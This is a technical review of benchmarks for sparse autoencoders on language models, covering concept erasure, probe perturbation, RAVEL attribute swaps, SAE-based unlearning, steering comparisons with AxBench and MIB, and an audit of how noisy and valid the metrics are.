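This test automates SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and zeroes those that seem irrelevant to its task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned it into a score for SAEs. The main dataset is Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with occupation and gender. The test has four steps:

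1. Choose two professions, such as professor and nurse. Build a biased training set that contains only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced test set with all four combinations of profession and gender.
2. Train a linear classifier on the biased set. Gender and profession match perfectly there, so the classifier learns to use both.
3. Train a second probe to recognise gender, and find the latents that contribute most to it.
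4. Set those latents to zero and measure how well the first classifier recognises professions in the balanced set.

A latent's contribution in the third step is:

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot p)\,(\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-})$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $p$ is the direction of the gender probe, and $\bar{a}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{-}$ are the latent's mean activations on biographies of women and men. If $d_i \cdot p$ is 0.5 and the means are 4.0 and 0.2, the contribution is 1.9. A dense latent with the same direction but means of 6.0 and 5.9 contributes only 0.05, so the formula gives little weight to latents that fire almost equally on both groups.

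The final score compares the improvement in accuracy with the largest improvement that could be expected:

$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

$A_{base}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the edit, $A_{abl}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession, without the bias. If these are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95, the score is 0.15/0.35, or 0.43, which means the edit has closed 43% of the gap between $A_{base}$ and $A_{oracle}$.

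A low score can have two causes. If the chosen latents carry little of the gender information, accuracy might rise only to 0.62, for a score of 0.06. If they carry all of it but also most of the profession information, accuracy might fall to 0.50, for a score of −0.29.

Karvonen and colleagues calculate the SAE's reconstruction error, zero the chosen latents, and then add the error back, so the edit removes only those latents' contributions. Any gender information that the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore stays in the activation, where the classifier can still use it.

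SAEBench uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as books and music. The misleading signal in the reviews is whether they are positive or negative. The benchmark repeats the test with 5 to 500 latents zeroed, but Karvonen and colleagues focus on 20, which a person could realistically inspect. Comparisons between designs were similar from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500.

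The 2024 paper also tried a version closer to SHIFT. It ranked latents by their effect on the biased classifier and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick out those unrelated to profession. Claude's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench omits the filter.

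Matryoshka SAEs did best on this test for Gemma 2 2B. Their training favours general latents. With a limit of 20 latents, an SAE with one broad latent for gender has an advantage over an SAE with dozens of narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs showed no such advantage on Pythia-160M.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Spurious correlation removal needs texts with two labels, such as profession and gender, which limits the choice of datasets. Targeted probe perturbation needs only one label per text. It trains a separate probe for each class, zeroes the latents that contribute most to one class, and measures how much every probe degrades. SAEBench applies it to five professions and five product categories.

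Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before any edit, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the latents for class $i$ have been zeroed. With higher scores being better, the definition is:

$$S_{TPP} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The first term is the drop in the intended probe's accuracy, and the second is the average drop for the other probes. The formula printed in the SAEBench paper has $A_{i,j} - A_j$ in both terms, which would give a good SAE a negative score. The published scores are positive, so they match the version above.

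In an invented example with three professions, every probe starts with an accuracy of 0.95:

| Latents zeroed | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Dentist | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Attorney | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The intended probes lose 0.30, 0.35 and 0.25, an average of 0.30. The average loss across the other six results is about 0.03, so the score is 0.27. Most of the unintended loss is between accountants and attorneys, which suggests that some of their latents respond to office work in general.

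Unlike the spurious correlation removal score, this score is not a share of the possible improvement. If half of the test texts belong to the class, a probe with no useful information left is right about half the time. A probe that starts at an accuracy of 0.95 can therefore normally lose at most about 0.45, so a score of 0.27 is better than it looks.

The scores were highest for SAEs with an L0 above 400, far above the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a low L0 forces several concepts into the same latent, which makes them harder to remove separately. This resembles the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at low L0. But spurious correlation removal, which also depends on separating concepts, did not show the same pattern.

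SAEs for a random version of Pythia-1B scored higher on targeted probe perturbation than SAEs for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the two sets of scores are not comparable, because probes on the random model are less accurate to begin with. But lower initial accuracy leaves less room for damage, so it does not by itself explain the higher scores. Probes that are barely right on many texts may be easier to disrupt. Chanin advises against evaluating SAEs with either this test or spurious correlation removal, partly because both scores can fall as training continues.

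### Swapping one fact with RAVEL

Both classifier tests can run on stored activations, without running the language model again. They show whether a concept is gone from the activation, but not whether the model's behaviour changes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures that change. Its dataset covers five types of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. A city's attributes include its country, continent and language.

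Suppose the aim is to change only the country that a language model associates with Paris. The test runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and records the SAE's latents on the city's name. Then, on a prompt about Paris, it replaces the values of the chosen latents with those from Tokyo and decodes the result. With the same latents swapped, the model should complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

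The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other city's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The main score, called disentanglement, is their average:

$$\text{disentanglement} = \frac{\text{cause} + \text{isolation}}{2}$$

Even a useless edit can score about 0.5 when the cause and isolation scores are averaged. An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of about 1. An edit that replaces all the information about Paris with information about Tokyo would ideally have a cause score of about 1 and an isolation score of 0.

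SAEBench tests attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender), using the 500 names and 90 prompt templates on which the language model is most accurate. It chooses latents by training a mask, with one on-off switch per latent, on 7,000 examples. Half of the examples train the mask to change the target attribute, and half train it to leave the others unchanged. The test then uses 3,000 new examples.

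For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that learns its own directions from the same kind of examples. It scored 0.87, which they treat as a practical ceiling. Chanin measured an average of 0.706 for a 65k-wide Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Its cause score was 0.676, so its isolation score must be about 0.74. The average is 56% of the way from the floor of 0.5 to the ceiling.

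The language model may be part of the reason scores remain below perfect. A city's country determines its continent, so a perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not store two such attributes separately, in which case no method can score 1 on both parts.

Reconstruction error also matters more in this test. Huang and colleagues point out that an SAE's encoding is fully reversible only if its error is zero. SAEBench does not add the error back for RAVEL, because doing so often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. This may be because the error from the Paris prompt still contains information about Paris, which interferes with the swap.

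### Unlearning

The unlearning test measures whether editing latents can suppress a whole field of knowledge. It follows the approach in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) and uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark.

SAEBench chooses the latents by comparing how often each one fires on two collections of text, a "forget" set about the hazardous subject and a "retain" set of ordinary Wikipedia articles. It excludes any latent that fires on more than a set share of the retain tokens, either 0.1% or 1%. From the rest, it takes the 10 or 20 that fire most often on the forget set. Whenever one of these latents fires, SAEBench clamps its activation to a fixed negative value between −25 and −200.

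Each SAE has 16 possible settings, which combine two thresholds, two numbers of latents and four clamping values. The test measures the language model's accuracy on the biology questions and on unrelated questions about US history, geography, computer science and ageing. It includes only questions that the unedited model answers correctly whatever the order of the answer options. This excludes most lucky guesses and makes the starting accuracy 100% on both sets.

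Only settings that keep accuracy on the unrelated questions above 0.99 count. Among these, the test picks the one with the lowest accuracy on the biology questions. Four invented settings illustrate the rule:

| Latents clamped | Clamped to | Biology accuracy | Unrelated accuracy | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −25 | 0.97 | 1.000 | Yes |
| 10 | −100 | 0.82 | 0.995 | Yes |
| 20 | −100 | 0.71 | 0.992 | Yes |
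| 20 | −200 | 0.45 | 0.960 | No |

The third setting is best because it makes the model fail 29% of the biology questions it could answer before. The fourth suppresses far more but does too much damage elsewhere. The cutoff is so strict that one new mistake on an unrelated set of 80 questions would reduce accuracy to 0.9875 and rule a setting out.

The unlearning test covers only one subject because Gemma 2 2B did poorly on the other test sets that Karvonen and colleagues considered. If a model cannot answer the questions before the edit, there is no knowledge to remove. A larger model could be tested on more subjects.

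A good score does not show that the chosen latents contain all of the model's knowledge of the subject. Farrell and colleagues found that setting latents to zero was ineffective and that negative values were necessary. An SAE's latents are never negative in normal use, so clamping them to negative values removes the concept and also pushes the activation in the opposite direction. This could stop the model from answering even if much of the knowledge remains in other latents. The clamping test is therefore weaker evidence of completeness than the two tests that use zeroing.

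Farrell and colleagues also compared SAEs with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an existing method that finetunes the language model. Editing several SAE latents together could suppress several topics, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU. They conclude that either the SAEs or the way of editing them would have to improve before the approach could compete.

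### Comparison with other steering methods

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford, compares SAEs with other methods of detecting concepts and of steering a model (changing its output towards a concept). It used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it.

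To steer with an SAE, they added a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it responded to an instruction. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept endlessly. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on five instructions and tested it on another five.

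Average results over the four layers were:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (finetuning with a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent matched by description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
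| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference-in-means method computes a direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It needs only 144 labelled examples per concept and no SAE, yet it beat the SAE latents on both tasks.

The average SAE steering score of 0.165 is very low in absolute terms. A response with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so at least 83% of the steered responses received a 0 on one or more of the three criteria.

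The results also show that detection scores can be a poor guide to editing performance. A linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the SAE latents. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering did not improve. The low detection score therefore came largely from poor matching of latents to concepts, but the low steering score needs another explanation.

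Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated descriptions, which often refer to particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B also came from the base model, because none were available for its instruction-tuned version.

### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong latents for steering. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly affect the model's output, so a description of the inputs that activate a latent can be a poor guide for steering.

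One latent at layer 8 fires strongly on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately has no clear effect, but strengthening it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another latent, at layer 22, promotes the word "hair", although the words it fires on most strongly are not about hair. At the right strength, it makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

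Arad and colleagues identify the second type with an output score. They first multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction most directly promotes. They then strengthen the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the token from the list that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the output score is the change in this quantity:

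$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

When the vocabulary is large and the token ranks highly, this nearly equals the increase in the token's probability. The "primary" latent has an output score of 0.000005 and the "hair" latent has 0.81. The calculation takes one run of the language model per latent and needs no labelled examples. In a sample of Gemma Scope latents, high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers.

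The team then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original AxBench result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
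| Prompting, original AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Part of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe came from repeating the test. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 when they repeated it without selecting latents, which is three quarters of the total gain. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or instability in the language model's ratings caused this rise. Selecting latents raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unselected result. They did not repeat the tests of the other methods, whose scores might also have changed.

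The selected average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the threshold, while the other methods were tested on all of them. The result is good evidence that the output score finds latents that steer well, but it does not show that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user chooses almost as well as finetuning can.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the descriptions instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each latent, they looked for a tag, such as "baseball", that matched the posts on which the latent often fired. After discarding rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each site.

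With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA result at several sites but stayed below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better labels. A control with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia descriptions gave results close to AxBench's original ones.

This comparison also favours the SAEs, because it starts with the latents that have the clearest labels and tests only those concepts. The labels are simpler too, and prompting improved when it used them. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each latent and write that AxBench used the same strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for every concept, so this is unlikely to explain the difference.

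Choosing a single best latent may also be too restrictive. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents with the highest statistical scores were not the best choice for steering, across several methods and tasks. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the concept tended to steer about equally well. Feature splitting would produce this pattern, and if it is the cause, a method that picks only the top few latents would miss part of the concept.

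### The MIB benchmark

Steering only requires the output to move towards a concept. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has a stricter test, similar to RAVEL's, of whether particular units carry a particular variable. Its tasks include RAVEL's cities, multiple-choice questions and addition.

In the multiple-choice task, one variable is the position of the right answer. For example, the right answer might be option 4 in one question and option 2 in another. If some units represent this position, copying their values from the second question into the first should make the model choose option 2 there. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

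Mueller and colleagues trained the same type of mask to choose among three kinds of units: SAE latents from Gemma Scope and *Llama Scope*, principal components, and the plain entries of the activation vector. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions from labelled examples, and a baseline that swaps the whole activation. The table gives averages over layers, with Gemma 2 2B first and Llama-3.1-8B second:

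| Units swapped | City's continent | City's country | City's language | Position of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 75 / 75 | 57 / 58 | 62 / 63 | 77 / 77 |
| Entries of the activation | 66 / 68 | 53 / 53 | 54 / 58 | 63 / 66 |
| SAE latents | 64 / 64 | 49 / 50 | 53 / 55 | 51 / 58 |
| Principal components | 63 / 62 | 47 / 48 | 50 / 53 | 52 / 53 |
| Whole activation | 48 / 53 | 49 / 47 | 45 / 47 | 44 / 46 |

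SAE latents did slightly worse than plain activation entries on the cities and clearly worse on the position of the right answer. For a city's country in Gemma 2 2B, they did no better on average than swapping the whole activation. DAS's lead is unsurprising because it learns directions for each variable. The comparison with plain entries is stronger evidence against SAEs, because both methods used the same labelled examples and chose units the same way.

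Low scores can have causes other than bad units. In the addition task, the variable was whether the model carries a one from the units column to the tens column. On Gemma 2 2B, every method scored between 29 and 33, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. The model may not use such a variable, or may not represent it as a direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, found that methods with non-linear components brought "substantial improvements" on this part of the benchmark. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from looking for single directions, a limitation SAE latents share with DAS and plain entries.

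MIB's score also does not depend on how many units the mask selects, so a mask could choose hundreds of entries that together encode a city's country, even if no single entry means anything to a person. The entries did worse than every SAE on SAEBench's sparse probing test, which limits the number of units. The MIB results are strong evidence against using SAE latents to edit a known variable when labelled examples are available, but they do not show that plain entries are as easy to understand as SAE latents.

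## How reliable the metrics are

Many of the gaps between SAEs on probing, interpretability and editing tests are only a few hundredths of a point, so they matter only if the tests can measure differences that small. Chanin, who is also one of SAEBench's authors, examined this in the 2026 audit. It covers both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Chanin sets five requirements for a good metric:

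- The same SAE gets nearly the same score when someone repeats the test.
- SAEs that differ get scores that differ by more than the noise.
- The score improves as an SAE trains.
- The ranking of SAEs does not depend on settings that should be interchangeable.
- Where the true features are known, SAEs that recover them better score higher.

Meeting one or two of these is not enough. For example, the length of an SAE's file name is perfectly repeatable and differs between many SAEs, but it does not measure their quality.

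### Noise between runs

Karvonen and colleagues required SAEBench's metrics to give the same score when run twice with the same random seed. The score still depends on which seed is used, so Chanin ran each test with five different seeds on the 65k-wide Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE never changed, so all of the variation in scores came from the tests.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference, one run per SAE | Three runs per SAE |
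|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k$ = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| sae-probes, $k$ = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.043 |
| SAEBench probing, $k$ = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| SAEBench probing, $k$ = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
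| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.048 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.023 |

The smallest reliable difference is a gap that two equally good SAEs would exceed only 5% of the time. If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. With $s$ known exactly, the limit would be 1.96 times that. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin uses the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, which replaces 1.96 with 2.78:

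$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

A gap of 0.02 at $k$ = 1 is therefore five times the limit on sae-probes but well within the noise on SAEBench's own probing test. Even a gap above the limit needs some caution when many SAEs are compared. If seven designs were equally good, about one of their 21 pairs would still exceed the limit by chance.

Repeating the test and averaging the scores lowers the limit. For $S$ runs per SAE, the audit's formula is:

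$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

With three runs, $t$ is 2.78 and the limit is about 2.3$s$. With five, $t$ is 2.31 and the limit is about 1.5$s$. The audit gives 1.6$s$ and 1.0$s$, which do not follow from the formula and would count too many chance differences as real. The 1.6 results from using 1.96 in place of 2.78. Repeated runs take fairly little compute. Each test except interpretability takes at most 40 minutes on one high-end GPU, and most of the interpretability test's time is spent waiting for the judge's replies.

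Chanin also reports the noise as a percentage of the mean, from 0.2% for sae-probes to 39% for targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents. These percentages exaggerate how much the metrics differ in noise, because they also depend on the size of the mean. SAEBench probing at $k$ = 1 has almost the same standard deviation as targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents, but its noise is only 1.2% of a mean that is high partly because guessing alone would score about 0.5. Targeted probe perturbation is unreliable at this setting because its scores are tiny. The smallest reliable difference is 0.039 and the SAE scored only 0.025, so one run could not reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero.

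RAVEL's main score, the average of its cause and isolation scores, varies much less than either of them. Its standard deviation is 0.001, compared with 0.019 for cause and 0.018 for isolation. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, so the errors must almost cancel. This is probably because a mask that changes the target attribute more often also disturbs the other attributes more often. Showing that one SAE has a better cause score therefore takes far more evidence than showing that it has a better average.

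The interpretability result fits the earlier finding that scores for single latents are unstable while averages are not. Part of the remaining noise comes from the choice of latents. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents each time, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, although it did not improve for a 16k-wide SAE.

The metrics ranked similarly by noise on three more public SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B. In the audit's own tables, some standard deviations differ between SAEs by much more than the factor of about two that Chanin gives as the maximum. For spurious correlation removal with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.007 on the Llama SAE and 0.060 on the GPT-2 one. At 0.060, the smallest reliable difference is 0.24, which is more than the GPT-2 SAE's score. The limits in the table are a reasonable guide for the steadier metrics, but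 the two classifier-editing tests need a separate estimate for each SAE.

### Scores that fall during training

To see how scores change during training, Chanin trained four SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and tested them at 28 points. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with a $k$ of 50 or 100. All had 32,768 latents and were trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Scores improved for reconstruction, both probing tests and interpretability, as did RAVEL's main score.

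Targeted probe perturbation improved for all four SAEs when the test zeroed 10 latents or fewer, but worsened for all four with 50 or more. Spurious correlation removal declined for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting from 2 to 500 latents, and for the Matryoshka SAEs at 50 or more. With 10 latents, the BatchTopK SAE with a $k$ of 50 lost 0.065 points per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens used for this calculation, which is three times the smallest reliable difference.

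At 500 latents, partly trained SAEs outscored fully trained ones. According to Chanin, this decline in scores with further training implies the clearly false conclusion that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but that overstates the result because the calculation leaves out the first 100 million tokens. In a separate test with 10 latents, an SAE with random weights scored close to zero on both metrics.

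It is also possible that training does make SAEs worse at some things. If a longer-trained SAE spreads gender over more latents, zeroing ten of them will remove less of the concept, and a lower score would be correct. A decline is therefore a reason to suspect a metric, but it doesn't prove the metric wrong. The case against the two tests is stronger because they also have problems on artificial data, where the right answer is known.

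The declines at 500 latents do not undermine most of SAEBench's published conclusions, because Karvonen and colleagues based those on 20 latents and had already found that results at 500 differed. At 20 latents, targeted probe perturbation scores declined for only one of the four SAEs, but spurious correlation removal scores still fell by 0.065 and 0.070 points per billion tokens on the two BatchTopK SAEs.

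### Separating similar SAEs

The four SAEs in this first set differ a lot, so a useful metric should separate them easily. Chanin compared the spread between the four SAEs' average scores with the random variation from one checkpoint to the next. The spread was 14 times the variation for MSE, between 5 and 7 times for sae-probes, about 4 times for SAEBench probing at $k$ = 1, 2.6 times for RAVEL's main score and 1.8 times for interpretability. For RAVEL's cause and isolation scores, the spread was no larger than the variation, so choosing the better of two SAEs from one checkpoint was close to chance.

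Spurious correlation removal reached 3.5 to 3.9 with 20 latents or fewer, higher than RAVEL or interpretability. This metric distinguishes these SAEs but may not rank them correctly.

Researchers who are improving a design usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. Chanin's second set has four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differ only in how many nested groups the training loss samples at each step, from one to four. Each version was trained three times with different seeds, on 300 million tokens. With 34 scores for every checkpoint, Chanin divided the variance of each score into three parts:

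$$\text{share}_{version} = \frac{V_{version}}{V_{version} + V_{seed} + V_{checkpoint}}$$

$V_{version}$ is the variance between the four versions' averages, $V_{seed}$ is the variance between training runs of the same version, and $V_{checkpoint}$ is the variance within a run.

| Score | Version | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, $k$ = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
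| RAVEL, disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| SAEBench probing, $k$ = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the version's share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials. In the real data, it exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 scores: MSE, explained variance, cosine similarity, the fraction of latents that are alive, sae-probes at $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 5, and RAVEL's main score. The first three measure almost the same thing, so the number of independent measures above 20% is closer to four.

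In the last row of the table, retraining the same version changed the SAEBench probing score far more than switching versions did. Training each version once and running the test 100 times would therefore give precise scores for those SAEs without showing which version is better. The smallest reliable differences given earlier apply only to comparisons between particular SAEs, such as two that someone has downloaded. Comparing designs requires training each one several times.

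The cutoff of 20% is somewhat strict, because steady improvement during training counts as checkpoint variance. KL divergence had a share of only 12%, yet the same version scored best on it in all three sets of runs. The four versions may also be almost equally good, in which case failing to separate them is not a flaw in a metric. The scores that did separate them had different winners, with one sampled group always best on reconstruction and two always best on sae-probes at $k$ = 5.

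The benchmark's other metrics also give inconsistent rankings. When Chanin ranked the SAEs by each metric, the average correlation between rankings was 0.44 for the four dissimilar SAEs but 0.08 for the four similar ones. For the similar SAEs, even the SAEBench probing rankings at $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 10 had a correlation of −0.4 with each other.

### Artificial data with known features

A repeatable metric could still rank SAEs wrongly, and checking this requires data in which the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built such data for *SynthSAEBench*, without using a language model. It has 16,384 features, each with a random direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. Every artificial activation is a sum of the features present, plus a fixed offset:

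$$x = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

Here $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero when the feature is absent. On average, 34 features are present at once, and some are far more common than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also copied several properties that cause trouble in real SAEs:

- Hierarchy: 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is, and only one branch below any feature can be active at a time.
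- Correlation: some features tend to occur together.
- Superposition: the directions overlap about as much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect from a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have too few.

Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the features. One of them, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, so two latents cannot both get credit for the same feature. It uses the pairing with the highest total absolute cosine and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. Suppose latent A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 with two features, and latent B has 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing A with the first feature and B with the second gives a total of 1.0, while the reverse gives 1.5, so the MCC is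 0.75.

The other score is F1, which compares each latent's firing with the presence of the feature it matches best. A latent that fires on 80 of the 100 inputs containing its feature, and on 20 inputs without it, has precision, recall and F1 all equal to 0.8.

The best design in *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97. The features were therefore easy to detect in the activations, but the SAEs missed part of them. This weakens the argument that SAEs do badly only because real models do not represent concepts as single directions.

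The data also shows that better reconstruction doesn't always mean better feature recovery. Matching pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the directions overlap more, these SAEs' reconstruction improved, but both measures of feature recovery got worse. The SAEs were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce their reconstruction error.

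#### Testing the metrics

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, in five designs at seven L0 levels, and built artificial versions of three tests. In the artificial probing test, for example, the task is to detect whether feature 1,347 is present. Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a language model, so neither could be included.

Chanin assumed that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. Test scores should therefore track the SAE's quality on those features but not on the rarer ones, which serve as a control. The table gives rank correlations between each test's scores and MCC at three settings, which are a $k$ of 1, 4 and 16 for probing and 10, 100 and 500 zeroed latents for the other two tests.

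| Test | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, one rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
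| Spurious correlation removal, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does well, with a positive correlation for common features at every setting and a weak one for rare features. But it is poor at separating good SAEs from very good ones. At $k$ = 16, almost every SAE detected single common features with more than 99% accuracy, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Targeted probe perturbation fails in two ways. With 10 latents, it is uncorrelated with MCC and negatively correlated with F1 (−0.69). It also tracks quality better on the control features than on the features the SAEs should have learned.

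Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable with 10 latents, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on it than a perfect SAE. Chanin built the perfect SAE so that its latents have exactly the right directions and activations for the 4,096 most common features. It may have scored lower because it represents the misleading signal with only one or two latents. Zeroing ten then removes at least eight others, some of which the classifier may need, so the test may give an SAE a lower score for isolating a concept well.

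Neither editing test has a setting that clearly works on both real and artificial data. On artificial data, targeted probe perturbation tracks MCC best with 500 latents, but its score at that setting falls during training on Gemma 2 2B. With 10 latents, the score rises during training on Gemma 2 2B but doesn't track MCC at all on artificial data. The settings are not fully comparable, because 500 latents are 12% of an SAE trained on artificial data but less than 2% of those trained on real data. Even so, Chanin's advice to avoid both tests is sound for deciding which of two SAEs is better.

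This advice narrows the evidence for one of SAEBench's main conclusions. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs do best on five of the eight metrics, but Chanin rejects two of those five. The remaining three are RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing.

#### How far the artificial data can be trusted

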